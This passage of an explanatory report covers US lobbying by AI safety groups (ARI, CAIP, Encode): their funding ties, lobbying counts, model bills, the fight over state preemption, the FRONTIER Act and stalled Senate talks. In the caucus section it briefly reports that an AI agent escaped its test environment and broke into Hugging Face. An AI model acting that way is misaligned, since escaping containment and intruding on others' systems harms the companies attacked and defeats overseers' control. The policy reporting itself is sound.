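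Anthropic's clearest link to ARI is through Carson, who also co-founded Public First Action, a separate 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and works on elections. Public First Action received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It has ties to three super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give directly to candidates. One of them, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to an affiliate. Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, still had $31.5 million after giving $20 million to its affiliates. All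 of these are election funds, so they don't count toward ARI's lobbying total. The Anthropic money doesn't show that the company has paid ARI, but it makes it harder for Carson to present himself as independent of the industry.

### How the groups compare with industry

The groups also reply that companies far outspend them. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) argued in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that the boom after ChatGPT had led AI companies to invest in shaping the rules as well as the technology. The best count of the lobbyists involved comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that itself wants stricter regulation of AI. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022.

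Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. About 90% of the lobbyists they found in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. The search misses anyone who used vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres. It also counts a full-time AI lobbyist the same as someone who raised the subject once while working mainly on taxes, so the total is a good measure of how widely interest in AI has spread but not of how much effort went into lobbying on it.

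Tanglis and O'Grady compared companies with other clients by counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a person with five AI clients counts five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82%. The other 1,094 belonged to universities, unions and advocacy groups of every kind, so AI safety groups can account for only part of these. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who reported work on AI, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55. In 2024, ARI had two in-house lobbyists and six at its largest outside firm.

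Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying on all subjects in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which falls within the range of estimates for ARI's first two years. ARI spent $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, about 70% of the $330,000 that OpenAI paid outside firms in the first quarter of 2026, though OpenAI's figure leaves out its own staff.

Green-Lowe's rough guess was that influencing Congress costs at least three to ten times the amount shown in lobbying reports, once think tanks, support staff and media campaigns are included. Counting hidden costs like these, such as Open Philanthropy's fellowships, would raise the totals for safety groups as well as for companies.

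## What did the groups ask Congress to do, and what happened?

All three groups wanted federal law to impose safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. It had also declined to bar states from regulating AI, an outcome that ARI, Encode and many others wanted.

CAIP wrote complete bills and looked for members of Congress to introduce them. ARI mostly endorsed or criticised other people's bills until it published its own blueprint in August 2026. Encode campaigned for state laws and against federal attempts to override them.

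| Proposal | What the groups did | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) and Responsible AI Act (2025) | CAIP wrote both | No known sponsor in Congress |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | CAIP and ARI endorsed it | Expired in January 2025 |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Encode lobbied on it and opposed it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill |
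| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Encode called it an improvement on an earlier draft; ARI agreed but wanted changes | Still before the House, in a revised version |
| Senate draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune (2026) | ARI and Encode signed a letter asking for strict rules | Stalled in September |

### CAIP's model bills

A model bill is a draft law that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a bill that would have created a federal regulator, defined levels of risk for AI systems and required permits. The bill also provided for hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection, and emergency powers against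 imminent threats.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. A forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quoted Politico Pro's report that the draft had no sponsors in Congress. By July CAIP was asking for less, which it attributed to the election and a short congressional calendar. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it sought agreement only on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

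The Center for AI Policy (2025) returned to the larger plan on 29 April 2025 with the Responsible AI Act. This version exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as AI built for narrow uses. Any other model would need a permit from a new Frontier AI Administration before release. The bill also set security standards for AI data centres, required them to check who their customers were, and clarified when developers would be liable for damage.

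Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion training a general-purpose model. It would first hire an independent auditor to judge whether its safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. If the auditor certified them, the Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards, such as tighter limits on help with dangerous pathogens, before issuing a permit. A rival that spent $200 million would need no permit, even if its model were just as capable.

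Green-Lowe argued that companies could legally release any model, however dangerous, and that it was unreasonable to rely on every developer always being responsible. CAIP closed about five weeks after publishing the bill. In November 2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed the bill among the ambitious proposals that advocates could have ready if a serious AI incident made Congress willing to act.

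### The objections in 2024

CAIP's first bill appeared as opinion in Congress was moving away from strict AI rules. Politico reported in 2024 that an industry campaign led by IBM and Meta mainly argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, said in April of that year that requiring licences for frontier models was "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could do serious harm, but thought his colleagues had become more realistic about what those harms might be. Lieu, his co-chair, wanted to hear of a specific harm first.

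Politico linked this scepticism to lobbying, noting that Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. The timing makes it plausible that they influenced him, but he might have reached the same view without them, and companies tend to seek out lawmakers who are already sympathetic.

CAIP answered both objections in a series of articles. On the evidence of harm, it conceded that there was more science to do but argued that the government could already start collecting reports from developers. On China, it argued that the United States could not win an AI arms race without better cybersecurity and better alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The China argument is a good reply to firms that object to security rules, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the model. It is a weaker defence of permits, which could delay American releases even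 if companies guarded their work well.

### A federal office with power to block models

On 19 December 2024 five senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, introduced a bill that came closer to meeting Lieu's demand. US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) named the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats it was meant to prevent. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed official.

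The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology. Before releasing one, a developer would have to run a test designed by the office and send it the results. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and prohibit the release if the safeguards against the named threats were too weak. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

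Under CAIP's bill, the company in the earlier example could not release its model until the regulator approved it, while under Romney's it would give notice and the office would have to act to stop the release. CAIP called Romney's approach a presumption of approval and counted it among the bill's business-friendly features. Romney's bill could still reach more companies, because its threshold was based on computing power rather than cost. It would cover the $200 million rival if that company's training run was large enough.

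Both groups praised the bill within days. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. Carson called it a major step forward in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. ARI's statement also presented the bill as protection against misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This overstated the bill's protection, because the text forbade the office to require tests for anything beyond the named threats and did not cover models that a company used only internally.

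The endorsements are not evidence that either group helped write the bill. CAIP acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass, and it expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the main dispute moved from what Congress should require to whether states could regulate AI on their own. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to get certain federal broadband money.

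Members of both parties opposed the measure. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June that Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had objected, as had Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey. Objections also came from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote a newspaper article against the measure.

Encode was lobbying on it at the same time. The specific-issues lines in the second-quarter report from Encode AI cover three subjects:

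- **The budget bill:** its provisions on preemption (overriding state laws), on how federal and state governments share responsibility for AI, and on digital infrastructure grants.
- **The annual defence bill:** a Pentagon research programme on AI reliability, and a proposal to add policies on weapons of mass destruction to some defence purchasing rules.
- **The TAKE IT DOWN Act:** its AI provisions, and its rules and funding for removing child sexual exploitation imagery from the internet.

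The report doesn't give Encode's positions, but Revanur made its view of preemption clear in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi. She said Encode had helped bring together conservative family groups, mothers who had lost children to addictive AI companions, performers worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. She believed this coalition had held off federal preemption so far, and that its members would not all have found one another without active coordination.

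The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. It is hard to tell from the margin who persuaded whom, because senators who had backed the measure, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was failing. Encode was also one of many opponents, including governors and senators. Revanur's account of building the coalition is credible, but she has a reason to emphasise her group's part.

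President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so anyone who wanted a uniform national rule still needed Congress to pass one.

By then the states had more laws to defend. California had enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing risks and report serious safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Revanur conceded that many companies were already writing such plans voluntarily. She thought the main benefit was that states would gain the staff and experience to act quickly if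 Congress did not.

### The FRONTIER Act

A week after Revanur's interview, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that it was worse than no bill.

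Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks before release, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
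- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a government-licensed private assessor, known as an independent verification organisation, to check continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

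The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. This definition is a more exact answer to Lieu's question than the one in Romney's bill.

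The bill also narrowed the override of state laws. States could not add new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Obernolte's office argued that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The override targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois, two of which Encode had helped to pass.

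Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, nevertheless called the bill meaningfully better than the June draft and credited its sponsors with listening to feedback. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also thought it an improvement but wanted critical changes. It objected mainly to the bill's standard for adequate safety, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. ARI pointed out that companies eager to release their models would make the initial judgement.

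### ARI's alternative

Two weeks later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which is a policy blueprint rather than bill text. The plan would cover developers that pass the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, a tenth of the sum in CAIP's 2025 exemption. ARI admits that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. It therefore wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

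Each developer would publish a safety framework, as state laws already require, but the federal government would set minimum standards for it. Federal examiners would test models and inspect the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private assessors could take on some of this work later if there were enough competent ones. Companies would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, since this automation could make models improve faster than regulators can update the rules. States could go further than the federal minimum. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

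The plan sets stricter standards than the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less freedom in an emergency. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. This may reassure companies that fear arbitrary shutdowns, but officials would have to prepare a legal case within three days, possibly about a system they barely understood.

### The Senate talks

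In September attention moved to the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft. OpenAI said it wanted national safety legislation and preferred action to a perfect policy, a position very different from the industry's campaign in 2024.

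The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they had done so. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

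On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode and 18 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum terms. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check every advanced model, and states to remain free to pass stronger laws. They would not have accepted a duty of care alone, because a company would be the first to decide which steps were reasonable. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

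The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

The letter probably did not cause the impasse. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns a week earlier, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was already describing a split over how far the bill should go. Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle. ARI probably had a route to Cantwell through her former aides at Neil Hill Global Strategies, so contact with her office is plausible, but this does not show that ARI shaped her views.

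### A new caucus and stronger bills

On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) describes the number of Republicans as notable given the White House's position. A caucus is a voluntary group with no power to advance bills. This one plans to promote bipartisan legislation and arrange briefings after AI incidents. Its founders cited a breach in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

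By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal safety standards. It could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.
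- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would rely on private assessors and set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles CAIP's permits, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act resemble ARI's examiners. Any of these bills that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

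### Did lobbying change the text?

The bills' treatment of state laws is the best evidence that the groups had influence. The June 2026 draft would have overridden those laws broadly, and the July bill would have done so more narrowly. In September, ARI and Encode asked Congress not to override stronger state laws, and none of the three December bills would do so. Calvin's remark about feedback also suggests that Trahan and Obernolte had heard from Encode or its allies before July.

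The changes have other possible explanations. Trahan had faced strong criticism over preemption even before the June draft came out, and the July breach made it harder to defend weakening any safety law. Obernolte, who wanted a uniform national standard, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. His absence alone could explain the last change.

A marked-up draft showing that a group's wording entered the bill after a meeting would be much stronger evidence, as would a statement from Trahan or her staff that a particular group had changed their minds, especially if earlier drafts confirmed it. Quarterly lobbying reports contain no such evidence, and much of the work happens in private. In his November post, ethanelasky wrote that people involved in drafting had described possible conditions for licensing private assessors. One would bar assessors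 that took money from funders with ties to AI companies, which he feared could exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports. He had seen no text he could share, and the rules of the event where he heard this did not allow him to name the speakers.
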